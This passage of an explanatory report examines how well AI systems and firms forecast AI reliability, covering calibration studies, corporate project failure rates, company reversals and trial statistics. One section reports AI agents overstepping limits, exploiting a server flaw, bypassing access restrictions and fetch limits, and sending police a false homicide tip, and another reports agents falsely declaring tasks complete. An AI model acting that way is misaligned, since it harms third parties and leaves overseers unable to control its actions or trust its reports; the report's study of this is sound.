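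The models' confidence fell during both successful and failed attempts, and the averages for the two stayed within 5 percentage points of each other, so the lower estimates don't show that the models were detecting problems. By the three-quarter mark, Claude Opus 4.5 had become underconfident but no better at predicting which attempts would fail.

For all three models, estimates made beforehand ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished work, but the differences were not statistically significant. Even the AUC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex may be no better than chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. On one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the estimate beforehand was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name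 of a setting. After seeing the finished code, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

### Lower numbers or better information

Looking for bugs improved calibration for all three models. In one task, an agent had to make a library website return an extra piece of information about each book. Its one-line solution failed. An ordinary review had given the solution an 85% chance of success, while the review that looked for bugs gave it 25% because a later step would drop the new information.

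An overconfident reviewer can become better calibrated without noticing such problems, by lowering every estimate by the same amount. This doesn't help the firm decide which solutions to reject. Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the prompt lowered estimates for solutions that worked and for those that failed, to tell whether it had added information.

GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points for working solutions and 12 for failed ones, so the prompt just made the model more pessimistic. Platt scaling, a simple statistical correction that fits a curve from stated probabilities to actual results, did better. It left an average calibration error of 1 point, compared with 30 for the bug-finding prompt. But it can't add information either. Since the original estimates had an AUC of only 0.58, well-calibrated versions of them would mostly lie close to the base rate of 35%.

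The prompt may have helped the other two models distinguish working solutions from failed ones. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 5 points for working solutions and 18 for failed ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 8 and 16. Neither difference was statistically significant.

A firm might use these reviews to decide which solutions need a human check. If it had accepted every solution rated at 70% or higher, ordinary reviews would have let through 72% of the failed solutions, and bug-finding reviews would still have let through 45%. The bug-finding reviews cost $0.52 each instead of $0.23, a small price for catching more failures.

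Review by a different company's model is not a reliable fix. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro both rated GPT-5.2-Codex's solutions higher than Gemini 3 Pro's.

### Whether models learn from their failures

Overconfidence can cost money if an AI system chooses its own work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model earned $1 for each success, lost $1 for each failure, and could decline any contract. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

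The models learned whether they had succeeded after each contract they accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made roughly no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly improved at distinguishing contracts it would complete from those it would fail. It earned more because it used its existing ability to rank tasks and began declining the ones it was less sure of. The models' choices were broadly sensible given their stated probabilities, so their poor decisions came from overestimating their chances of success.

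Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident, including on 1,140 short programming tasks, though most models ranked those tasks by their likelihood of success better than chance. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues later saw Claude Opus 4.5 become less confident. A firm therefore can't assume that a change in confidence during a task means the same thing for every system. Models that reason at length before answering were no better at forecasting their own success than models that don't.

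Keeping a record of past predictions may not help either. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had GLM-4.7 agents write programs to find recurring patterns in DNA. Before each test, the agent wrote down a predicted range for the program's score. In the five versions of the experiment that included this step, only 32% to 61% of scores fell inside the range, and that share did not rise over a run.

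The agents attached no probability to their ranges, so these percentages alone don't show poor calibration. If an agent meant that the score had an even chance of falling inside the range, 50% would be ideal. In four of the five versions, most of the scores that missed the range fell below it, which is stronger evidence of overconfidence. Making predictions didn't improve the agents' programs, since agents that skipped this step scored at least as well.

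Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Confidence Comes from Experience* by calculating a success rate from the model's record. Their method finds 50 past tasks that resemble the new one and on which the model stated a similar confidence, then calculates how often the model succeeded on them. It averages this rate with a new estimate that the model makes after reading about those tasks. Withholding the 10% of results the system was least confident in raised the success rate among the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points on agent tasks. That is close to the largest gain possible from withholding a tenth of the results, so in the best case nearly all the withheld results were failures.

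### Training an agent to predict failure

A developer can also train a model to make better forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, mostly on simulated household chores. At each step, the agent stated the probability *c* that it would eventually succeed. Its reward included

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is 1 minus the Brier score, and on average it is highest when *c* equals the true probability.

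Hathidara compared four versions of the training. Depending on the version, the AUC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to 0.74–0.79, and the average calibration error over all steps fell from 42 points to 5–12. Among the 10% of early steps on which the agent was most confident, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to 56–66%. The agent's overall success rate stayed at about 20%.

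Much of the improvement in calibration came from the agent learning that success was rare, which lowered its average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. To find out what else the agent had learned, Hathidara controlled for two things that can make forecasts look better than they are.

Failed attempts tend to run longer than successful ones, so an agent that just lowered its confidence at every step would seem to foresee failure. Over whole attempts, step count predicted the outcome better than the trained agent's confidence did. But over the first three steps, step count was no better than chance, so the agent's improvement there must have come from something else.

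The other is the difficulty of the task. Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found that, on the household chores, training did not clearly improve the agent's ability to tell them apart. The agent had learned to recognize sooner which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts. In a second simulated environment, it did get better at telling attempts apart in the first few steps. Few tasks had both successes and failures, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the chores.

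An organization deciding what work to give a system needs to know which tasks will fail. Training helped much less with recognizing whether a particular attempt had succeeded, which the organization needs to know when deciding whether to accept the result.

### Results from newer models

Models released in 2026 still often overestimate how well they will do before they start a task. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, on forecasting its own success on two sets of computer tasks. It succeeded on 73% of attempts at the easier set and 62% at the harder one, and its forecasts were too high by 13 and 15 percentage points. Two small models overestimated their success by 22 to 41 points. All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but not by enough.

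The gap between forecast and actual success can be much larger on work at the edge of a model's ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. On the 87 that turned out to be clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%).

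Some of this gap comes from how the model chose the problems. If a model keeps only the tasks it rates highly, the list will include many that it has overrated. Asking a system which of a firm's tasks could be automated would produce a list with the same flaw.

The forecasts still helped to rank the problems, with an AUC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The AUC is very uncertain because there were only nine successes, but a mathematician choosing where to use computing time would have done better to start with the problems the model rated highest.

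After finishing a task, newer models can report very accurately whether they succeeded if they can check the result. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on putting advanced mathematics into a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. The models' final reports on whether they had succeeded were correct in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and all ten errors were false claims of success. This doesn't show that the models could have predicted these results before starting.

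Without such a check, an agent's report that it has finished a task can be weak evidence that it succeeded. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests in which researchers altered websites to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared nearly every task complete, although 54% to 85% of those attempts had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 declared only about 65% of its attempts complete, but 55% of the attempts it declared complete had failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro once submitted a product return, received a fake confirmation and stopped without checking the order. An insurer's agent could likewise accept a false payment confirmation without checking that the payment went through.

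An agent's records sometimes contain evidence that it failed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed submissions by coding agents. In at least 43, the agent had run a test that the submission later failed in grading, and its most recent result on that test was a failure. A firm could catch such cases by reading the test results instead of asking the agent how confident it is.

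### Using a stated confidence

An AI system's stated confidence is most useful for deciding which finished work to review or redo first. In the study of research questions, 88% of answers with a final confidence below 90% were wrong, and these errors made up 76% of all errors. Restarting the agent when its final confidence was low raised accuracy more than interrupting it midway, for a similar number of steps.

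The remaining answers still needed checking before release. Those averages imply that roughly a third of the answers given at least 90% confidence were also wrong, so an insurer with a 95% deployment threshold can't treat a stated confidence of 95% as meeting it.

An organization also cannot choose between AI systems by comparing their forecasts of their own success. On one task in the study by Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B failed every time.

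## Canceled projects, reversals and company surveys

Organizations have now approved, tried and dropped many uses of AI, but the three widely cited failure rates (40%, 80% and 95%) do not measure how often an organization was wrong about what AI could do.

### Where the failure rates come from

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The only survey in its announcement is a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, which covered their organizations' investment in agents but not cancellations. In that poll, 19% said their organizations had invested significantly.

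The forecast period doesn't end for another year, and the forecast will be hard to check even then because the announcement doesn't define what counts as a project. Gartner described most agent projects at the time as early experiments. Companies run experiments partly to find out what to drop, so a company that cancels four in ten may be making good decisions.

In a 2024 study of failed AI projects, the American research institute RAND attributed the 80% figure to "some estimates" and compared AI projects with other IT projects. The press often credits the figure to RAND itself. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* presents it as RAND's finding and calls it twice the failure rate of technology startups that don't use AI, though RAND didn't compare AI projects with startups.

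For its own research, RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail. Interviews like these can't establish a failure rate. Two common explanations were that leaders misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem they wanted AI to solve, and that organizations lacked the necessary data. Managers might have explained the failures differently, since engineers may notice their leaders' mistakes more readily than their own. According to ITPro, RAND also pointed out that IT projects of every kind fail for reasons beyond the technology, such as poor execution.

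The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025) by MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. It is the only one of the three figures based on the researchers' own data about results, but descriptions of those results conflict. The summary states that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". Another passage, quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), is about pilots rather than organizations. It says that 5% of them are "extracting millions in value" and that most of the others have no measurable effect on profit and loss. A Fortune article quoted in beSpacific's *MIT report* describes the successful 5% as pilots that rapidly increased revenue.

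These definitions aren't interchangeable. If 5% of pilots succeeded independently of each other and every organization ran 20, about 64% of organizations would have at least one success. "Zero return" is also very different from "less than millions". A claims assistant that saves an insurer $300,000 a year has a positive return, even though the saving is less than millions and may be too small to notice in a large company's accounts.

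According to the Fortune article, the MIT researchers interviewed 150 leaders, surveyed 350 employees and analyzed 300 public AI deployments. Outsiders can rarely tell how much profit a deployment has made, and companies choose which deployments to publicize. The 95% figure is therefore a rough measure of early financial returns and doesn't show whether the systems did their tasks correctly.

### Why projects end

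A company may cancel a project because the AI costs too much to run, even though it does exactly what the company predicted. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on the consulting firm McKinsey's 2026 survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries. Operating costs had limited AI use at about a fifth of the respondents' organizations. For coding agents, the companies that benefited most from AI reported this problem about three times as often as the others. A company can evidently run into cost limits because a tool is useful and its staff use it heavily.

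Connecting AI to existing systems is another obstacle. Gartner warns that fitting agents into older software can disrupt work and require expensive changes. An insurer's model might interpret exclusion clauses well, but the project could fail if the insurer's older policies are unreadable scans, or if handlers never wrote down the exceptions they make. Arvind Karunakaran, a Stanford researcher quoted by Stanford HAI, suspects that many in-house projects go wrong early, in the dealings between developers and other employees. A project can also end because a new chief executive has different priorities.

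A project may also survive with an unreliable system because staff quietly correct the system's mistakes, and the company will then count it as a success. A company can learn about its judgment from a project only if it knows what it predicted, how often the system succeeded, and why the project ended or continued.

Failure rates also leave out uses that organizations wrongly rejected, because those never became projects. Employees' private use of AI is some evidence of these missed uses. Fortune (2025) reports the MIT study's finding that workers at more than 90% of companies use personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40% of companies pay for official subscriptions. So at half or more of the companies, employees have found uses for tools that their employer hasn't bought. Some of those employees may be wrong about how well the tools work, and some employers may have declined to buy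 them for privacy reasons. The startup experiment described earlier is better evidence of missed uses because it had a control group.

### Three success rates from one survey

McKinsey's survey shows how much a success rate depends on the definition of success. Among respondents who use AI in their own work, 80% said it had made them more productive. Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organization's operating profit, and 6% both attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. A journalist could report a failure rate of 20%, 63% or 94%. The 94% comes from the strictest definition and is almost the same as MIT's 95%.

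The 37% is about the same as in 2025, although the share of organizations using AI on a large scale rose from 38% to 44%. All these figures are respondents' own estimates, which can be badly wrong, as participants' estimates were in METR's first trial. Profit can also understate AI's benefits. Many respondents who saw no effect on their organization's overall profit still reported financial benefits in particular departments. And if every insurer handles claims more cheaply, competition may lower premiums and leave profits unchanged.

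The survey gives an early indication of how agents have fared since Gartner's forecast. Among organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share using agents on a large scale rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, while among smaller organizations it stayed at 22%. These figures are consistent with Gartner's forecast, since a company can cancel several agent projects and expand another. For the same reason, a high cancellation rate wouldn't mean that companies were giving up on agents.

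### Expected job cuts, a year later

Few surveys measure both what organizations expect from AI and what later happens. McKinsey's does this for staff numbers. In the summer of 2025, McKinsey asked how AI would change the total number of employees over the following year. In May and June 2026, it asked how AI had changed that number over the past year and what respondents expected next.

| Effect of AI on number of employees | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Expected in 2026 |
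|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Increase | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Don't know | 12% | 13% | 8% |

More than twice as many respondents expected cuts as later reported them. Respondents also overestimated increases. The two surveys had somewhat different participants, but Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both.

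Respondents reported what they expected, but not how confident they were. Someone who thought cuts were only 55% likely would presumably still have said they expected a decrease. If the 32% who expected a decrease were all only that confident, and were well calibrated, about 18% of organizations would have made cuts, even with none at the other organizations. The actual figure was 14%, so respondents were probably overconfident even under this generous assumption.

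Tinkoff and colleagues give totals for each year without matching each organization's forecast to its result. The share of forecasts of cuts that were right could be 44%, if every organization that made cuts had expected to, or about 14%, if the forecasts were no better than chance. The totals can therefore show poor calibration, but they can't measure discrimination.

Staff numbers are also an indirect measure of what AI can do. An insurer might find that AI handles food-spoilage claims reliably and move the staff who handled them to injury claims. Another might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Respondents clearly misjudged how quickly their organizations would use AI to cut staff, but not necessarily what AI could do. Their forecast of cuts has since risen to 39%. That could prove right, because models have improved, but the error in the previous forecast is a reason to doubt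 it.

### Companies that changed course

Some companies have announced what they expected from AI and later admitted they were wrong. Ford's case is most clearly about reliability. The carmaker had relied on automated systems for quality checks. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, as saying the company "mistakenly" thought it could get a high-quality product just by introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements. In June 2026, Ford announced that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because its AI tools had not performed as well as expected (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants ...*).

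Ford kept using the tools. A spokesperson told Bussewitz that AI, combined with the engineers' expertise, had been important to the company's recent gains in quality. Ford seems to have misjudged how much AI could do without experienced people, a common question in feasibility judgments.

The case of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is less clear. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* reports that Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the assistant did the work of 700 employees. Finextra reports that he also hoped to reduce the workforce from 3,800 to 2,000, largely through AI. By May 2025, he had concluded that the company had focused too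 much on cost and that this had led to "lower quality". Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna was hiring human customer service agents again.

But Klarna kept using the assistant. CX Dive reports that it still handled two-thirds of inquiries after the change of course, and that Klarna had seen a 25% drop in repeat issues since the launch. Klarna also wanted the new human agents to replace thousands of outsourced workers, not the AI. The company correctly predicted how many inquiries the assistant could handle but underestimated how much human service its customers would need. "Lower quality" could mean that the assistant gave wrong answers, which would be a reliability failure, or only that customers with difficult problems couldn't reach a person.

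Commonwealth Bank of Australia may have misjudged its staffing needs more than its AI's performance. In 2025 it introduced a voice bot for customer calls and announced 45 job cuts in customer service. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but staff reported rising workloads, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. After the Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the bank reversed the cuts and apologized. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it blamed not the bot but its own assessment, which "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

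Even if the bank's claim about the bot was correct, it doesn't obviously justify the cuts. Divided among 45 employees, 2,000 calls a week is about 44 calls each, or nine a day. If they worked 35 hours a week and only answered calls, each call would have to last about 47 minutes to fill their time. The bank may have had other reasons to think it needed fewer people, but an accurate forecast of the bot's performance would not have prevented this mistake. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the union disputed the reduction in calls, so the bot may also have fallen short.

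Nobody knows how common such reversals are. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had either rehired some of them or regretted the decision. That figure combines two different outcomes, and regret doesn't show that the AI was unreliable. Companies may also rehire people without announcing it, as one executive told Bussewitz. But some people who describe a trend work for firms that profit from hiring, such as the staffing company Robert Half. New hiring also doesn't prove that AI failed. Illingworth reports that IBM is tripling its graduate hiring while its human resources agent answers 94% of queries.

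Public examples of AI exceeding an organization's expectations are harder to find, partly because a company that underestimated a tool has no layoffs to reverse. In one modest example, Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 Klarna's assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents, up from the 700 Klarna had claimed two years earlier. But the 700 figure described the assistant's work at the time and wasn't a forecast, and some of the increase may have come from having more customers.

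McKinsey's survey suggests that the surprises in software development have been more pleasant. Van der Veken comments that until recently many leaders thought AI was beyond their own technology teams. In 2026, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. The survey reports these decisions but doesn't show how well the software built in-house worked.

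### A developer surprised by its own models

AI companies also fail to predict what their systems will do, even though they know far more about them than their customers do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

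In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions did not prohibit submitting forms. On July 18, 2026, on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model sent the police an invented witness report. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

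Anthropic's staff had tried to list the harmful things the model might do, but the list was incomplete. They had not misjudged its ability, since filling in a web form is easy for a current model. An organization that judges an AI use feasible also has to predict what harmful things the AI might do, and a success rate may not help. For example, an insurer's AI agent could settle a claim correctly and also report the customer for fraud without grounds.

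Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This explanation fits the false tip less well, because the model doesn't seem to have met any obstacle. A rule against submitting forms might have prevented the false tip, but a persistent agent may try to work around such a rule.

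Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, but it has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". The false tip was in its logs for 72 days before Anthropic found it, and an insurer whose agent was making false fraud reports would need to find out much sooner.

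## Trial runs and other ways to calibrate predictions

An insurer can most directly find out how often a system gets coverage checks right by having it do some and counting the correct ones. Other remedies have had some success in tests. Fewer people gave AI every task when it was presented neutrally, AI reviewers were less overconfident when asked to look for bugs, and predictors that use a task's features ranked unfamiliar questions better than chance. But only a trial measures how a particular system performs on the insurer's own claims.

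### How much a clean trial proves

Suppose the system checks 30 claims and gets them all right. If its true failure rate is *p* and the results are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean trial would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For trials of about 30 runs or more, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

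| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Thirty runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. A firm needs 59 such runs to support a claim of 95% success and 299 to support a claim of 99%. The last row comes from *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same formula to limit false alarms from a detector of AI-written text.

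A good system can easily fail such a strict test. The firm in the first section had 60 reliable uses among 200 proposals. Suppose the reliable ones succeed 99% of the time and the others 90%. If the firm required 59 runs without a failure, it would approve about 33 of the reliable uses and probably none of the others. Its panel of managers had approved 48 reliable uses, but also 42 unreliable ones. If the firm instead ran each use 93 times and allowed one failure, it would approve about 46 of the reliable uses and still probably none of the others. A system with a 5% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing either test, so the longer test is no more lenient toward unreliable systems. But the firm would have to grade up to 18,600 results instead of 11,800.

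### What makes the calculation wrong

The formula holds only if the trial cases resemble the real work. The World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026) describes a global company in which one regional division processes 97% of its invoices without human intervention and another only 67%. The second division has messier invoices or less suitable systems, so success in an AI trial at the first might not carry over to the second.

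The results also have to be independent. Suppose an insurer tests 60 claims, six from each of ten brokers, and the system gets either all of a broker's claims right or all of them wrong, depending on whether it can read that broker's forms. The trial then contains only ten independent results, and a perfect score is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Running 20 claims three times each has a similar problem, because a system that processes a claim correctly once will often do so again.

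The firm has to decide on the number of runs in advance. If it restarts the count after every failure, almost any system will pass eventually. A system that is right 93% of the time will get 59 in a row after about 1,000 runs on average. Testing many systems also makes a lucky pass more likely. If a firm tests 20 systems that each fail 5% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one will complete 59 clean runs.

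*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method that lets testers check results as they come in. After each run, the method updates an upper bound on the probability that the next case will reveal a failure nobody has seen before. Testers can stop as soon as the bound is low enough, and the statistical guarantee still holds. The method assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the same source.

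Finally, the graders have to notice mistakes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that finding no side effects means little unless someone looked for them thoroughly. If an insurer's graders catch only half of the system's errors, 59 runs with no recorded error are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%. Graders can also mark correct work as wrong. Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer service benchmark because other researchers had found errors in them. Agents were much more accurate on the remaining 26. They also looked better calibrated, because a faulty answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

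### When repeated runs disagree

A firm may want to compare several setups before choosing one for a full trial. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured how many runs such a comparison takes. Its agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the redshifts of galaxies from images. The researchers varied the instructions, time limit, language model and other settings, and ran each setup five times.

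In 42% of the setups, the agent finished the task on some runs but not on others. That share ranged from 18% to 72% by task. The agents had only 5 to 20 minutes, so a firm with looser deadlines might see fewer unfinished runs. But scores also varied among runs that made a genuine attempt. Only 46% of that variation came from differences between setups, and the rest came from differences between repeated runs of the same setup.

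Averaging several runs reduces this noise. If a share *r* of the variation between single runs reflects real differences between setups, the share for averages of *n* runs is

*nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.46, five runs raise the share to 0.81, just above the usual standard of 0.8. Reaching that standard took four to seven runs on three of the tasks and 54 on the fourth, where the setups had nearly the same scores. Five runs can therefore be enough to compare setups, but they can't show that the best one is reliable, because even five successes are compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

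Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on a set of 500 software tasks. A setup's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, by the same analysis, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

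Even the measured amount of variation in results can change between rounds of testing. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes testing a Sonnet model five times on each of 87 tasks. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Its results varied on 22 of the 87 tasks in one round of testing, and on 23 in another round that used only 50 of those tasks.

An AI may also fail a trial mainly because its instructions were poor. In Wiedmann and colleagues' main experiments, which used three Qwen models, the information an agent received affected its score more than the model's size did. When agents had only the task description for the redshift task, about nine in ten finished runs barely beat a trivial answer or did worse. With a full recipe, every finished run matched the specialist model's score. Agents also predicted their own scores much more accurately when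 they had the recipe. An insurer that tests a system with vague instructions could wrongly conclude that AI can't do the job.

### The invoice test

In the World Economic Forum article, Rui Yang Teo describes testing four AI setups, with a co-author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on the same 44 faulty invoices. The most capable and expensive setup resolved 91% of them without human help, the lowest share of the four. A budget setup resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved all 44. Every failure came from identifying duplicate invoices, which required weighing five competing rules. Teo explains that the most capable model gave hedged answers on borderline matches that a simpler model flagged.

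The ranking could be due to luck. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends comparing settings on the same tasks with a test that counts only the tasks where their results differ. The premium and mid-priced setups differed on four invoices, and the mid-priced one did better on all four. If the two were equally good, four differences would all favor the same setup one time in eight. The mid-priced setup's perfect score is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 6.6%.

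The definition of success matters here too. If the premium model hedged by passing an invoice to a person, its failure took up some staff time, whereas a model that wrongly decides two invoices don't match could lead the company to pay twice.

The experiment supports testing whole setups more than it supports avoiding expensive models. When the researchers kept the premium reasoning model but gave it a cheaper document reader, the setup used about 68% more computation per invoice because the agent had to clean up the text first. A stronger model may be worth paying for in other work. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of model mattered most in a simulated supply chain. The best setups cut costs by up to 67% compared with human teams, although results still varied from run to run.

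### Using a pilot to decide what people check

A pilot can also help a firm decide which answers to release without review. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method in which experts grade a sample of the answers that each possible rule would release. The method then selects the rule that automates the most work while keeping errors among the released answers below a set limit. The firm also sets an acceptable chance that the selected rule will exceed that limit, for example 5%.

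Choosing a rule and testing it on the same cases would overstate how well it works, because the rule that does best on any set of cases usually does so partly by luck. The method avoids this by testing all the rules together and adjusting for the number of comparisons. Chatrath and colleagues instead choose the cheapest rule that meets the target on one set of cases, then test it unchanged on another.

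Neither method can compensate for a system whose stated confidence is no better than chance at separating its correct answers from its mistakes. In that case, people will have to review nearly everything to meet a high target.

### Correcting forecasts from past results

A firm can improve its forecasts by recording each one, comparing it with the result and adjusting the next. For example, a panel could estimate the chance that each of 150 proposed uses will prove reliable, and the firm could then test them all.

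| Panel's forecast | Proposals | Proved reliable | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 70% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 50% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

The panel is overconfident by 20 percentage points at every level of confidence, so the firm should treat a 90% forecast as 70%. On these proposals, the correction would improve the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.22. If the firm requires at least an 80% chance that a use will prove reliable, the correction would also stop it from approving the uses the panel rates highest without further testing.

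The correction keeps the proposals in the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.68. It also doesn't help the firm tell which 15 of the 50 favorites will disappoint. For that, the panel needs better information about the proposals, such as results from a short trial of each.

AI systems can also become better calibrated without getting better at ranking tasks by how likely they are to succeed. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than older models' did. On a set of general assistant tasks, however, recent models were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse.

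The correction needs a fairly long record. If 35 of 50 proposals succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%, but if 7 of 10 succeed, the range is 40% to 89%. A firm with only ten results should therefore adjust its forecasts by less than the full 20 points. The record must also include some proposals that the panel would have rejected, or the firm can't correct its low forecasts.

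### Whether forecasting skill carries over to AI

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast comes from tournaments on world politics, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Good Judgment Project won. The project trained forecasters to avoid common biases, had them work in teams, grouped the best forecasters together and refined how it combined their forecasts.

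The project randomly assigned the training, so the training's effect is fairly clear. It took no more than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 12%, depending on the year. One lesson was to start from how often similar events had happened before, and forecasts that did this tended to be more accurate. Taking part in an earlier year did not by itself make people more accurate.

Feedback also seems to matter. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) cite studies showing that meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers are well calibrated in their own fields. All of them get regular, clear feedback. Managers who approve AI projects seldom do, but an insurer could give its panel similar feedback by running short trials every month.

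It is less clear that any of this carries over to AI. Practiced forecasters can do well in a new field. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that one such group appears to have beaten infectious disease modeling experts on several questions about the pandemic. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that good calibration in one domain doesn't guarantee it in another. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), professional forecasters underestimated progress on two AI benchmarks in a 2021 contest, and again in a follow-up for 2023. As described earlier, superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but they came closest to predicting how few beginners would complete laboratory tasks.

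Most of those forecasts were about models that did not exist yet. A manager usually has to predict whether an existing system can do a particular task, and researchers don't seem to have tested whether forecaster training helps with that. Feedback alone may not be enough, since people in the earlier experiments with trivia questions and photographs learned little from it. The advice to start from similar cases seems most likely to help managers, because a firm can look up how often its past trials of similar tasks succeeded.

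### Staged deployment and repeated testing

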